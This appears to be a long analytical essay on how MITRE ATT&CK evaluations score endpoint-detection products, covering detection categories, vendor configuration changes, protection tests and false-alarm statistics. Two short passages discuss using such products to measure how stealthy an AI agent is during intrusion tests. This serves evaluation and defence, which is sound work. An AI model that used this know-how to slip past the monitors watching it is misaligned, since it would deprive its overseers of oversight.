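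CrowdStrike called telemetry necessary but not sufficient. Its *MITRE ATT&CK* stressed that a person has to analyse raw telemetry before anyone knows that something malicious has happened. The company therefore argued for automatic detections and for tainted telemetry, which leads the analyst from an alert to the related events.

Each company was defending results that made its product look good, but their arguments are compatible, because telemetry helps defenders investigate an intrusion and alerts help them notice one. The invented product's 80% is a fair estimate of how much of the attack an investigator could reconstruct, and the 40% is a better indication of how many chances the defenders had to notice it.

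MITRE dropped the telemetry category in 2024, which stopped vendors from presenting stored records as detections. As a result, a "none" in 2025 may mean either that the sensor missed the action or that it recorded the action but raised no alert. The vendor would have to repair the sensor in the first case and write a better rule in the second. Testers who use an EDR product to measure an AI agent's stealth also need to know which happened, because an agent whose actions left no record is harder to investigate than one whose actions were recorded but raised no alert.

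### What a technique label is worth

The case for technique labels is that they save analysts work. An alert that reads "suspicious activity" doesn't show whether someone has stolen a password, copied a file or run an unusual update. If it reads "OS credential dumping", the analyst knows to find out whose passwords were in memory and change them. Shen and colleagues found that alerts for some techniques had broad coverage but little detail. In the 2020 round, every product that could see input capture, such as keystroke recording, also marked it as suspicious, but the typical detection fell between the general and tactic categories. The researchers expect administrators to spend more time on such vague alerts.

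Analytic coverage does not reflect this difference, since a general detection counts as much as a technique detection. Shen and colleagues therefore propose a confidence score. They give four points for technique, three for tactic, two for general and one for telemetry, then divide by the maximum for all visible substeps:

Confidence = (4 × technique + 3 × tactic + 2 × general + 1 × telemetry) / (4 × visible substeps)

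The invented product's score is (8 + 3 + 2 + 4) / 32, or about 53%. The score distinguishes a detailed detection from a vague one, but its weights are based on intuition, and a technique label has no particular reason to be worth exactly twice as much as a general alert. The formula also leaves out the substeps a product missed, so a product that showed only one of ten substeps would have a confidence score of 100% if that detection named the technique.

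The case against technique labels is that a vendor can attach them without much understanding of the attack. A rule can add "account discovery" every time someone lists the accounts on a computer, even though administrators do this every day. The label is correct, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether an intruder is responsible. MITRE evidently saw the problem, because under its definitions for the 2020 round, an ATT&CK label on an event was not enough for a tactic or technique detection. The product had to connect its description clearly with the behaviour under test.

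A label can also make a product's coverage look broader than it is. NetSPI, in *Painting a Threat Detection Landscape*, objects that people treat detecting one procedure, or one way of carrying out a technique, as covering the whole technique. The evaluation results support this objection. Shen and colleagues report that every product in the 2020 round showed the technique "archive collected data", in which an intruder packs up files before removing them. In 2022, only one of 30 products did. The products are unlikely to have lost the ability, so Shen and colleagues conclude that attackers can carry out the same technique in ways that require different means of detection.

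MITRE Engenuity says it varies the procedures in its emulations so that the same behaviour appears in more than one form. This makes a lucky match less likely, but no script can include every form. A technique label in the results therefore shows only that a product recognised what MITRE's red team did in that evaluation.

The label has also become less useful for telling the best products apart. In the 2025 run after configuration changes, Sophos reported technique detections for 86 of 90 substeps and at least a general detection for the other four. That is 100% analytic coverage and 96% technique-level coverage, which leaves very little room for a better product to score higher.

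### Equal weight for unequal actions

Every substep counts equally in the coverage figures, whether the attacker steals the administrator's password or checks the time. ESET complained about this after the 2024 round, arguing that most of the substeps it had missed, such as individual calls from a program to the operating system, were of little or no value to an analyst. It said defenders could discover the same activity by other means and reconstruct the attack almost as well without detecting those substeps.

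ESET had an obvious interest in playing down its misses, but Shen and colleagues independently support the principle that some misses matter more than others. They examined two points in the 2022 round when the attacker loaded a malicious file. Failing to record either one counts equally as a miss. Yet without a record of one, a defender could hardly connect the later actions with the original break-in, while a missing record of the other made no difference to the reconstruction.

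Because substeps are weighted equally, an attack also counts for more if MITRE divides it into more substeps. Sophos reports 62 substeps for the Scattered Spider scenario and 28 for Mustang Panda. A product that detected every Scattered Spider substep and nothing else would have 69% coverage, while one that detected only the Mustang Panda substeps would have 31%, even though a customer might fear Mustang Panda, a Chinese espionage group, more than the criminals of Scattered Spider.

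Better weights would be hard to choose, because a bank and a ministry may rank the same actions differently, and vendors would lobby for weights that favoured their products. Choosing them would also bring MITRE close to publishing a ranking, which it has always avoided. Minor actions are arguably worth counting too, because a patient intruder may do nothing conspicuous for a long time. Equal weighting is crude, but anyone can check it and recalculate the result with other weights. Buyers would benefit from looking up the substeps a product missed before they compare totals, since a difference of three percentage points may consist of trivial events or include the theft of every password in the company.

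### How consistently MITRE can judge

MITRE's categories require judgement, so similar evidence might receive different labels. MITRE has taken several precautions against this. According to Palo Alto Networks' guide, vendors must provide proof for each substep, and a detection of one technique does not automatically count for others in the same step. MITRE reviews screenshots and its notes from the test, asks vendors follow-up questions, and considers their comments on preliminary results. It also runs the attacker's procedures in a separate laboratory and examines the traces to define what should count as a detection. Since 2020, its category definitions have referred to detection criteria assigned to the behaviour under test, which leave the judges less freedom than a general description would.

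The simpler categories help too. In 2018, the judges had to decide whether the logic behind an alert was complex, and MITRE's definition of general behaviour referred to "reported complex logic". This suggests the judges relied at least partly on what vendors told them about how their products worked. In 2019, they could award a modifier called "innovative" at their discretion. NSFOCUS believes that round's many labels made classification harder and gave vendors some room to soften a poor result. MITRE removed most of the labels a year later.

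The categories leave some room for interpretation. A product can earn "technique" without giving the ATT&CK name if its description of the action provides an "equivalent level of enrichment", and reasonable people may disagree about whether a description is detailed enough. The feedback stage may also push results upwards, because vendors have a reason to contest labels that are too low but not to report ones that are too high. The best way to check how consistently the labels are applied would be to have two judges label the same evidence independently, without knowing the vendor, and to publish how often they agree. Until someone does this, a difference of one or two substeps between products is too small to support a firm conclusion.

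### Why results from different rounds do not form a trend

A company may want to know whether a product has improved since an earlier round, but MITRE has changed the meaning of the labels several times. Shen and colleagues criticise MITRE for not mapping most of the 2018 categories onto the later ones. The table shows how three pieces of evidence would score under different rules. The column for 2020 to 2023 assumes that the rules stayed the same, as NSFOCUS reports for the 2022 round and Shen and colleagues suggest for the next.

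| Evidence | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 to 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A record of a command, without a judgement | Telemetry | Telemetry | Telemetry | None |
| The record with an automatic "Discovery" tag | Enrichment | Tactic | Tag alone not enough for tactic | None without an alert |
| System logs that an analyst fetches from the machine | No explicit rule | None, with a modifier | Telemetry | None without an alert |

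The invented product would have had 80% visibility in 2023. Under the 2025 categories, six of its ten substeps would count as "none", so the highest figure anyone could calculate from its results would be 40%. A chart of the two figures would show a large drop even though the product had not changed.

MITRE also changes the attacker and the network between rounds, while vendors change their products and configurations, so nobody can tell from two scores alone which change caused the difference. Forrester notes that most vendors used to enter their EDR tool, but in 2025 they combined various modules. Trend Micro, for example, added network security, cloud security and exposure management to its endpoint product. This also complicates comparisons within the 2025 round, because a customer who buys only the EDR tool does not get the product that MITRE tested.

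Palo Alto Networks published a chart of technique-level detection rates from 2020 to 2024 for itself and its largest competitors. Technique is the most suitable category for such a chart because its basic meaning has stayed fairly stable. But the test itself changed: the number of substeps went from 174 to 109, then 143, then 80, and the attacks moved from bank robbery to ransomware and macOS. A rising rate may mean the product improved, the attacks became easier to label, or the vendor got better at preparing for the test.

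The 2020 and 2022 rounds can be compared more reliably because MITRE used the same categories in both. Shen and colleagues found that average analytic coverage across techniques, as a share of visible substeps, rose from 69.8% to 85.5%, and they attribute the rise to better products. They may well be right, but a change of procedure alone can have a large effect, as when "archive collected data" went from full visibility to being visible to only one product in 30.

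Shen and colleagues note that MITRE does not publish the underlying system logs and network records, so outsiders can't make the series consistent by relabelling the old results. They could instead replay one of the public emulation plans against successive versions of a product and score every version with the same categories. That would show a real trend, but only for that attack, and vendors would have had years to study the plan.

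## What vendors may configure before and during the test

The labels a product receives depend partly on its settings, which the vendor chooses. Vendors install their own software, as AttackIQ describes for the first round, so MITRE doesn't have to master up to 30 different products, and no vendor can blame a poor result on a tester who set up its product badly. But this arrangement also gives control of the settings to the vendors, who have the most to gain from a good result.

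### What vendors know in advance

MITRE names the adversary months before a round, according to IT-Administrator. In 2024, vendors had to prepare within the roughly ten months between the call for participation and the results. Chelmo (2026) writes in *Decoding the 2025 MITRE ATT&CK® Evals* that vendors' engineering teams spend months preparing the product. MITRE's Lex Crumpton told Dark Reading that vendors also get a "techniques and scope document", although it doesn't reveal which techniques MITRE will choose.

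Kaspersky's *ATT&CK Evaluation Insights* argues that knowing which group the test emulates gives vendors no serious advantage, because an attacker can carry out the same technique in many ways. But Shen and colleagues argue that defenders who know about an attack beforehand can adjust their products to it, so the test does not show how the products would perform against real threats.

The 2022 results partly support Kaspersky. Every vendor knew the adversaries, yet only one of 30 products showed the intruder packing files for removal. But a vendor can benefit from advance notice without guessing the exact procedure. If the group often steals passwords, engineers can turn on more detailed logging wherever Windows stores them and make the relevant rules more sensitive. A company that doesn't know who will attack it would have to do the same for every kind of attack and put up with the extra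 data and alerts.

### Settings before the attack

In the APT29 round, MITRE expected vendors to enter their products with default settings, according to Kaspersky. Vendors could change the settings before the test if they reported the changes. MITRE then published the changes so that customers could apply them and reproduce both the attack and the product's response.

Vendors also had to keep their products from blocking the attack during the detection tests. Kaspersky reports that some developed an "inform-only" mode, while others turned off every feature that could block the attack.

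The published configurations vary in how much detail they give. MITRE's *HanSight Configuration*, from the APT29 round, describes a product that analyses logs from other software. Many of the records came from Sysmon, a Windows monitoring tool. The document gives the Sysmon version, lists the types of event it captured, and comes with the configuration file. HanSight had also set up more than 1,000 blacklist and whitelist entries for these events. A customer with the same product could copy much of this setup.

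By contrast, the settings in MITRE's *Bitdefender Configuration* take up two lines. EDR was on, and all prevention engines were on in report-only mode. The other settings may all have been defaults, but a customer cannot confirm that.

A configuration page can also show that a vendor entered something other than its usual product. Jiang, in *Understanding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Carbanank FIN7 Evaluation Results*, gives the example of Elastic, which left its own EDR sensor out of the Carbanak and FIN7 round and instead used its own software to analyse records from the free logging tools Winlogbeat and Sysmon. Elastic's detection figures alone would not have shown this.

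### From a missed substep to a new detection

Vendors can reconfigure their products and try again after the red team has run the attack against the initial configuration. In the APT29 round, they could ask MITRE for permission to tune their products on the third day. In 2024, according to Forrester, MITRE set aside a day for changes and retests between the detection runs and the protection tests.

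Suppose the red team steals passwords from the memory of LSASS, as in the earlier example, and the product shows nothing. The vendor knows what the attacker did and when. Its engineers find that the sensor does not record when one program reads another's memory, so they get MITRE's permission and turn on that recording. The red team steals the passwords again, and the product raises an alert that names credential dumping. MITRE records a technique detection and adds the configuration-change modifier.

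The 2018 rules that NSFOCUS reproduces required the evidence for such a detection to include the reason for the change, how the vendor had made it, and how a customer could request it. The red team has to repeat the action only if the product never recorded the event. If the product stored the event but does not display it, the vendor can change the display or write a new rule and apply it to the stored data.

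MITRE used a single modifier for all of these changes in 2018. In 2019, it separated changes to the user interface from changes to detection, which covered both new data and new ways of processing it. Jiang describes three kinds for the 2020 round:

| Kind of change | What the vendor does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User interface | Displays data the product has already recorded | Account creation appears in the console |
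| Detection logic | Adds or adjusts a rule | A new rule recognises password theft |
| Data source | Switches on a source of data that was not fully active | The sensor starts to record memory access |

The kinds of configuration change matter to customers because they have different drawbacks. Displaying stored data usually adds little burden, while collecting more data uses storage and computing power, and a more sensitive rule may raise more false alarms.

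The boundary between display changes and detection changes is not always obvious. In one of MITRE's examples from 2019, a vendor changes a setting so that the product adds the label "Discovery" to certain commands. MITRE classed this as a detection change, although it looks like a change to the display. The label also raises the result from telemetry to tactic.

OpenText's *MITRE ATTACK Evaluations Round 3* describes what one vendor changed during the 2020 round. ArcSight, a log-analysis product that now belongs to OpenText, ran with one package of rules on the first two days. On the third day, the vendor replaced it with an "optimized" package to catch "a lot more use cases" that the first had missed. OpenText warns customers that the second package also produces more false positives. MITRE did not yet count false positives in that round, so the results included the extra detections but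 not the extra false positives an analyst would have had to review.

### How many detections depended on changes

In the Carbanak and FIN7 round, Jiang found that 24 of the 29 vendors made configuration changes, which accounted for 9% of all detections. Shen and colleagues counted 7,350 detections in that round, so about 660 depended on a change. Jiang gives an average of 28 such detections for each of the 24 vendors, or about 670 in total. He works for CyCraft, one of the participants, so it is reassuring that his figures agree with an independent count.

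The vendors' change totals ranged from 4 to 88. The round had 174 substeps, so the vendor with 88 may have needed a change for up to about half of them. The share could be lower because MITRE recorded several detections for the same substep.

Most of these detections were in the highest category:

| Category after the change | Share of detections that depended on a change |
|---|---:|
| Technique | 67.9% |
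| Telemetry | 17.6% |
| General | 9.6% |
| Tactic | 4.9% |

If vendors had mainly been fixing sensors that recorded too little, telemetry would probably have made up a larger share. Many seem to have used the retest to get the best label available.

Shen and colleagues' quality scores, which drop when detections are delayed or depend on a change, suggest which vendors relied most on changes. OpenText and Deep Instinct had the lowest scores in the 2020 round, at around 60%, meaning that about four in ten of their visible substeps involved a delay or a change. SentinelOne, ReaQta and CyCraft had almost perfect scores. The score does not separate changes from delays, but OpenText has confirmed that changes contributed to its result.

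In other cases, configuration changes made almost no difference. Trend Micro reported an overall detection rate of 91.79% in the APT29 round with the changes and 91.04% without them, a difference of one substep.

The 2025 results show that a product can score close to the maximum without changes during the test. IT-Administrator counted only tactic and technique detections that did not depend on a change, and three of the 11 products scored 89 or 90 out of 90. But the median was 33 and the lowest score was 10.

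### What a change does to the percentages

The invented product from the previous section had two technique detections among its ten substeps. Suppose one of them appeared only after a configuration change. A buyer who wants to know how the product performed before the change has to remove that detection and find out what the product originally showed for that substep.

| Measure | With the change | Without it, if telemetry was already there | Without it, if nothing was there |
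|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Visibility | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| Analytic coverage | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Technique-level coverage | 20% | 10% | 10% |

Analytic coverage falls by ten percentage points in both cases. Visibility falls only if the product had shown nothing before the change.

In one case from the APT3 results, the red team looked up a setting in the Windows registry, and Endgame's product recorded the command as telemetry. That gave the product visibility for the substep without a configuration change. After a change, it also raised a general alert about a rapid series of such lookups.

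This calculation counts telemetry only if it is available to the user. If the sensor had recorded the event but the console could not show it, the product would get no credit before the change, and visibility would fall to 70%. The percentages would be the same if the sensor had recorded nothing, but the vendor would have much more to repair. A buyer can tell the two situations apart only from the kind of change the vendor made.

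MITRE dropped telemetry as a category in 2024, so a substep without the change scores "none" in both situations. Determining visibility before the change therefore requires evidence beyond the detection category.

### Whether vendors should get a second chance

MITRE describes its approach as "purple-teaming", in which attackers and defenders work together to improve the defence. If that is the aim, it makes sense to let vendors fix a gap during the test, as soon as someone finds it, and then to check whether the fix works. The retest also shows whether the product is unable to detect an action or only had the wrong settings.

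Vendors sometimes make mistakes when they set up their products. Cynet's *Seeing Through the Vendor Spin* argues that retests make no sense in real-world scenarios, but accepts that a testing team may have got the configuration wrong. Without a retest, a vendor that forgot to switch on a standard feature would get a result that poorly reflects the product its customers use.

Customers may have to tune their products too. Shen and colleagues found that products often need extra manual work to detect techniques that depend closely on the local environment, such as stealing passwords saved in a browser. Only four products in the 2022 round could detect such techniques without that work. Customers can also learn from the changes vendors make during a test. Wolf & Company's *Using the ATT&CK Evaluations to Fill Defensive Gaps* notes that readers of the published 2022 results for CrowdStrike's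 managed service can see the changes and apply them to their own systems.

The objection to counting detections made after a configuration change is that the vendor already knows what its product missed. Palo Alto Networks, which took part in the 2024 round, argues that security teams cannot try again on the same attack step. For example, an intruder who has stolen a password without setting off an alert has no reason to steal it again, so a defender who then writes a new rule gets no second chance to detect the theft. The company recommends using detections after a change only for information, not to judge how effective a product is.

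IT-Administrator similarly notes that such a detection tells buyers whether the vendor can set up the product to detect an attack the vendor already knows, but not whether the product would have detected it without that help. That information matters to a customer only if its own staff or a service provider can do the tuning. The new rule may also fit the red team's procedure so closely that it would miss another way of doing the same thing.

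The objections are stronger for some configuration changes than for others. If the vendor switches on a documented feature that customers can use permanently, the new detection is reasonable evidence of what the product can do. A detection from a rule the vendor wrote after watching the attack is much weaker evidence, at least until someone has tested the rule against a different procedure and counted its false alarms. Buyers who want to estimate how a product would handle an unfamiliar attack are better off excluding both kinds of detection.

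### The charge of a "MITRE mode"

Chelmo, who directs product marketing at the security company Exabeam, claims that vendors under pressure to do well often go beyond ordinary tuning and adapt a product to the evaluation until it no longer matches what customers use. He calls the result "MITRE Mode". He adds that many vendors are accused of using settings that would take up too much computing power on a working network. Chelmo knows the industry well, since Exabeam's software works with EDR products from many vendors, but he names no vendor that did this.

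Forrester also wrote after the 2024 round that vendors claiming 100% were probably doing at least one of three things, one of which was turning on settings unrealistic for a real network. It did not name a vendor either. IT-Administrator repeats the claim about unrealistic settings but attributes it to Chelmo, so its article is not independent confirmation. The article also cites a CrowdStrike blog post which acknowledges that vendors can tune their systems before the test and adjust them during it. The post does not establish how many vendors used unrealistic settings.

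The best evidence for special settings comes from OpenText, which set ArcSight's "suppression list" to one minute during the 2020 evaluation instead of the default 24 hours. If this setting controls how long the product holds back repeated alerts, as its name suggests, an analyst on a busy network could have received far more of them than with the default. This supports the claim that at least one vendor used a setting for the test that differed from its normal product. It does not support the claim that the vendor used a secret version, because OpenText published the setting and offered both rule packages for download, labelling the second "recommended".

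Chelmo suggests that buyers treat frequent configuration changes during the test as a sign of a MITRE mode. This is a poor indicator because the modifier covers only changes made after the test begins. A vendor that tuned its product perfectly in advance would need no changes during the test, while one that brought its ordinary product might need many. The near-perfect quality scores in 2020 could therefore reflect either good default settings or thorough preparation.

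His proposals for the test itself are more useful. He suggests that testers get an off-the-shelf version of each product from a reseller, which would prevent vendors from supplying a special one. He says researchers at the University of Piraeus in Greece have done this. He also suggests measuring how much each product slows down the computers, which would expose settings that make them too slow for any customer to use.

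Chelmo's most serious allegation is that many vendors in the 2023 Turla round obtained a leaked version of MITRE's testing tool and added it to their products' threat intelligence, the information a product uses to recognise known threats. If so, the products could have identified MITRE's files without recognising any of Turla's behaviour, and their results would be much less relevant to a real attack by the group. But Chelmo does not name the vendors, explain how the tool leaked or provide any evidence, so the allegation is not enough reason to dismiss the 2023 results.

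## Tests of blocking, alert volume and false alarms

In the first two rounds, MITRE tested only detection and had vendors disable blocking, so the results did not show whether a product would have stopped the attack. MITRE also did not count false positives (alerts about harmless activity), so a product that flagged nearly everything on the network could have scored very well.

### How MITRE added blocking

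In the early rounds, vendors pointed out where they believed their product would have blocked the attacker. Frank Duff, who led the Evaluations, mentioned this when MITRE Engenuity announced the Carbanak and FIN7 round, and said that new protection tests would show whether the vendors were right. The tests were optional, and MITRE Engenuity reported that 17 of the 29 vendors took them.

According to Jiang, MITRE divided the 20 main steps of the attacks into ten tests, five for each group. In each test, the red team carried out the actions in order until the product blocked one, then skipped the rest of that test. MITRE had removed the dependencies between steps, so a product that blocked the first action in the first test still faced the other nine tests. MITRE also barred products from blocking certain actions.

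The 2022 round had nine protection tests. To pass one, a product had to block at least one of its substeps, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Exploring Protection Tests in MITRE Round 4*.

### What an early block hides

A "blocked" result means the product stopped the attacker at some point in the test. That point matters because two products can pass the same test by stopping the attacker at very different stages.

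Suppose a test has eight substeps. Product A deletes the intruder's program as soon as it arrives, at the first substep. Product B lets the program run and stops it at the fifth, when it tries to read passwords from memory. Product A protects its customer better in this attack, since the intruder achieves nothing. But the red team never carries out the other seven substeps against Product A, so nobody learns whether it would have noticed the password theft. If the next intruder brings a program that Product A doesn't recognise, the test result is little help in predicting what will happen.

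The third test of the Carbanak and FIN7 round, which covered password theft, had a similar result. Jiang reports that 12 of the 17 products deleted the attacker's tool, a renamed copy of the well-known password-stealing program Mimikatz, as soon as it arrived. Four others allowed it onto the computer but blocked what it did next, and one vendor's test computer broke down. Jiang had hoped to learn how products deal with suspicious behaviour and found the results disappointing, since for most vendors the test showed only that their product could recognise a famous tool.

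Microsoft says its product blocked the attack at the earliest stage in every test that year. Blocking an attack that early is best for the customer, but it leaves the product's handling of later stages untested.

Some products ask the user whether to allow an action, and MITRE marked these results with a "user consent" modifier. Jiang thinks this option suits actions that are part of everyday work but can also serve an attacker. It protects less well than an automatic block, though, because a user who has just fallen for a deceptive email may also approve the next request.

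Percentages don't show how early a product blocked an attack. Product A and Product B each blocked one test out of one (100%) and one substep out of eight (12.5%), but Product A stopped the attack four substeps earlier. A buyer learns more from the position of the block, such as "first of eight" or "fifth of eight", and a note that the later substeps never ran.

### Shorter tests in 2024

MITRE responded to early blocks by starting closer to the behaviour it wanted to test. In the "micros" it wrote for the 2024 round, the intruder has already broken in and carries out a few techniques that MITRE says attackers often use together. No micro depends on the success of an earlier one. MITRE Engenuity's *Ransomware Protections Micros* (2024) lists three kinds of behaviour: finding and stealing files, finding and encrypting files, and spreading automatically to other machines.

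These tests seem to have been harder to pass. William Booth, who managed the Evaluations, stressed in CyberScoop's *Latest round of MITRE ATT&CK evaluations put cybersecurity products through rigors* that products cannot count on blocking an attacker's first action. The article adds that many vendors struggled with the later stages because ransomware can resemble normal file encryption. Trend Micro's *MITRE ATT&CK 2024 Results for Enterprise Security* reports that its product stopped 70% of the threats, though the company had taken 100% for granted in earlier rounds. The figure is the vendor's own, but companies have little reason to understate their results.

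ESET objected that many of the tests were isolated actions that were not clearly malicious, and that blocking them on a customer's network could do harm. A real attack involves many actions, and a product can use the earlier ones to judge the later ones. ESET conceded that its own protection could improve, so it had a motive to criticise the test. But Forrester, which had no product in the round, also warned against expecting a product to block every test. One test involved packing up files and sending them out of the network, which employees also do for legitimate reasons.

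An early block in a long test prevents evaluators from observing how the product would handle the later steps, while a short test presents those steps without the history that would have made them suspicious. Running both would help, because it may be reasonable for a product to block an action within a full attack but allow it in isolation.

The 2024 protection tests came after the day for configuration changes, which also affects what their results mean. CyberScoop reports that the red team used new malicious activities in this phase, so vendors could not simply write rules for what they had already seen, but the products may still have changed since the start of the round.

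### The seven protection tests of 2025

MITRE gave protection more weight in 2025. ESET reports that nine of the 11 participants took the protection tests. Forrester lists seven protection tests and says they were meant to show how much an attacker achieved before the product intervened, such as whether they had already stolen passwords or secured lasting access.

| Test | Subject | Type of test |
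|---:|---|---|
| 1 | Theft of login details | Attack |
| 2 | Manipulation of an identity provider | Attack; MITRE dropped the test |
| 3 | Movement from an unmanaged device to a managed one | Attack |
| 4 | Malware that gives the attacker initial access | Attack |
| 5 | Malware and movement to other computers | Attack |
| 6 | Harmless activity only | False-positive test |
| 7 | Break-in to Amazon's cloud service, AWS | Attack |

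Without the second and sixth tests, five attacks remained, so a vendor that claims to have blocked 100% of attacks in this round may be referring to five tests.

Protection scores for the cloud test depend heavily on the unit of counting. CrowdStrike (2025) describes an attacker who used stolen login details, created a role with administrator rights and started a new machine in the cloud. The product then cut off the stolen account and shut the machine down. CrowdStrike includes this in its claim of 100% protection. VectorCertain, which sells a competing product, counts substeps instead and says the best vendors blocked one of the 13 in this test, or 7.7%.

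VectorCertain also puts the highest overall protection score at 31% and says CrowdStrike shared it. Part of the difference from CrowdStrike's 100% probably comes from the choice of unit, since a product that ends an attack with a single block gets little credit if every substep counts. VectorCertain also treats the abandoned identity test as a failure by every vendor, although MITRE gave no vendor a result for it. Neither percentage is a sound basis for a purchase. Buyers would do better to check MITRE's own results to see where each attack stopped.

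### Harmless activity as part of the test

False positives matter more when a product can block activity, because a mistaken block interrupts legitimate work. MITRE began measuring them in 2024, when MITRE Engenuity announced background noise and false-positive rates as new features of that year's evaluation round.

According to Palo Alto Networks, MITRE planted 20 harmless events in the detection phase and 30 in the protection phase, imitating normal business activity that a product was supposed to leave alone. Under MITRE's definitions, which AhnLab reproduces, a harmless action in the detection tests is "reported" if the product raised an alert that identified it as malicious, and "not reported" otherwise.

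Forrester welcomed the change because vendors could previously make their products sensitive enough to alert on everything, which had distorted results. Booth's comments to CyberScoop suggest this was a real problem. He said some products had higher false-positive rates than detection rates, and certain vendors combined 100% detection with a 90% false-positive rate. If he was referring to the 20 events in the detection phase, such a product flagged 18 of them. Its perfect detection rate would then be almost worthless, because it raised alerts about nearly everything, harmful or not.

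Sophos' *Game of clones* notes that in the 2025 Scattered Spider scenario, legitimate administrators used several of the same commands as the intruder, for instance to find out which servers manage the network's logins. The intruder could not be identified from the commands alone. Sophos considered the intruder's use suspicious because the user had logged in remotely from an outside address and such commands were rare on that machine. The overlap makes this test harder than one in which harmless and harmful actions look different.

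The sixth protection test contained no attack. MITRE calls it a noise scenario for evaluating false positives. The ideal result was no alerts and no blocks, but Forrester reports that Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos blocked activity. If nine products took the test, a third of them interfered with legitimate work. The test contained only a small selection of activity, which MITRE had chosen for the purpose, so it doesn't show how often these products would do this on a customer's network. Even so, a vendor's blocking results need to be read alongside its behaviour in the noise test.

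The second test failed for a related reason. The attacker manipulated the trust settings of an identity provider, a service that confirms users' identities for many other services. According to Forrester, MITRE dropped the test because the attack was difficult to distinguish from legitimate administration. An administrator may have to change the same settings to connect a new service. Whether the change is malicious depends on who makes it and why, and a product may have no record of either.

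Dropping the test was fairer to the vendors than scoring them on an ambiguous action, but it removed a case that defenders find especially hard and that matters in attacks like Scattered Spider's. The remaining results cover only actions that MITRE could classify with some confidence.

### Why a low false-alarm rate can still mislead

Even a product that rarely mistakes harmless actions for attacks can produce mostly false alarms, because harmless actions are so much more common. Suppose there are 100 malicious actions and 10,000 harmless ones on a network, and a product flags 90 of the malicious actions and 1% of the harmless ones, which is 100. Of its 190 alerts, 100 are false alarms, or about 53%.

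In general, let *M* be the number of malicious actions, *B* the number of benign ones, *r* the share of malicious actions the product flags and *f* the share of benign ones it flags. Then:

Share of alerts that are right = *rM* / (*rM* + *fB*)

Small changes in *f* matter far more here than changes in *r*:

| Malicious actions flagged | Benign actions flagged | Alerts | Share that are right |
|---|---|---:|---:|
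| 90 of 100 | 100 of 10,000 (1%) | 190 | 47% |
| 100 of 100 | 100 of 10,000 (1%) | 200 | 50% |
| 90 of 100 | 10 of 10,000 (0.1%) | 100 | 90% |
| 90 of 100 | 1,000 of 100,000 (1%) | 1,090 | 8% |

Perfect detection raises the share of correct alerts by only three percentage points. Reducing false alarms to one in a thousand raises that share to 90%. The last row shows the same product on a busier network, where fewer than one in ten alerts is correct.

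MITRE's test has a very different ratio of malicious to benign events. The 2024 round had 80 malicious substeps and, by Palo Alto Networks' count, 20 benign events in the detection phase. The same product would flag 72 of the substeps and, on average, 0.2 of the benign events, so more than 99% of these alerts would be right. That percentage would greatly overstate the accuracy a buyer would see in practice.

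Twenty events are also too few to reliably detect a false-alarm rate of 1%. If the events are independent, a product with that rate has about an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of flagging none of them, and a product with a 5% rate has about a 36% chance. Zero false positives in such a test therefore rules out a very high false-alarm rate but can't reliably distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 5%.

MITRE's planted events may also be harder to distinguish from attacks than ordinary office work is, because testers have little reason to include actions that no product would flag. A product that flags 5% of these events might flag far less than 5% of everything employees do. The results are best for comparing products, and a company that wants to know how many false alarms to expect has to run the product on its own network.

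Harmless activity matters just as much when an AI intrusion test uses an EDR product as its measuring instrument. If the product raises 50 alerts while an AI agent is at work and 45 in an equally long period without it, most of the 50 probably have nothing to do with the agent's behaviour, even though the total makes the agent look conspicuous.

### How many alerts the products raised

The false-positive count covers only the planted events, so in 2024 MITRE also began publishing the total number of alerts each product raised in a scenario, along with their severity. Jiang had seen the need for this three years earlier, when he pointed out that the test network for Carbanak and FIN7 had at most ten or so computers and that a larger network would multiply the noise.

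Forrester found that a few products gave full visibility with fewer than ten alerts per attack. Others raised thousands, and one raised more than a million across the three scenarios. Counting only alerts of high or critical severity narrowed the gap, but counts still ranged from under ten for some vendors to more than 5,000 for one.

Zugec (2024), in *The Numbers Game*, reports that the competitors of his employer, Bitdefender, raised an average of 35,000 alerts but a median of 209. The median is the better guide to a typical product, since a few extreme results can pull up an average. His figures also seem to be calculated differently from Forrester's. The round had 19 participants, so at that average Bitdefender's 18 competitors would have raised 630,000 alerts in total, fewer than Forrester attributes to a single vendor. Zugec may have averaged over individual scenarios.

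Forrester converted the alert counts into storage costs. It assumed that each alert takes up one kilobyte, that storage costs $0.30 per gigabyte and that the LockBit ransomware hits 10,000 computers. The cost then ranges from less than one cent to about $471, depending on the product, which implies between two and about 157,000 alerts per computer. Storage is inexpensive even at the upper end, and the larger burden is the analysts' time. At one minute per alert, an analyst would need more than 2,600 hours to review 157,000 alerts from a single computer.

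### Alerts and cases

Alert counts are hard to compare because many products group related alerts into a case, also called an incident. An analyst can then open one case and see a stolen password, a suspicious login and copied files together. A fair count has to reflect this grouping, but it is not obvious how.

How noisy a product looks depends on whether MITRE counts alerts or the cases that group them. Suppose one product raises 200 alerts and groups them into two cases, while another raises 40 and leaves them separate. The first looks five times as noisy as the second if MITRE counts alerts, but only one-twentieth as noisy if it counts cases. Its user may have only two cases to open, but somebody may still have to read the hundred alerts in each.

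CrowdStrike says MITRE's measure covers the alerts an analyst would have to assess and decide how to handle. If so, the measure should favour products that group their alerts, and the 2025 results are consistent with this. Forrester reports that CrowdStrike, Cybereason and ESET showed only a handful of detections per scenario, while Sophos and Trend Micro showed hundreds. It stresses that the products with fewer detections did not necessarily pick up less activity, because they often combined alerts into cases. ESET says its product presented the entire Mustang Panda scenario as a single incident.

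The measure may instead be unfair to products that rank alerts without grouping them. Many of the alerts from Sophos and Trend Micro were of medium or low severity, and Forrester thinks the console may have hidden some of them. An analyst who looks only at urgent alerts would have had less work than the totals suggest. The breakdown by severity helps, but each vendor rates its own alerts, so two vendors may rate similar alerts differently.

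Vendors' comparisons can also mix incidents with alerts. Zugec compares Bitdefender's average of three incidents with the 35,000 alerts of other products. Some of those products may also have grouped their alerts into incidents, so the comparison probably exaggerates Bitdefender's advantage.

A product may also raise few alerts because it misses much of the attack. ESET puts its 2025 detection score at 66.67% (60 of 90 substeps) and defends this as a deliberate choice to show analysts only what they need. That is a reasonable design, but a buyer can recognise it only by reading the alert count together with the coverage.

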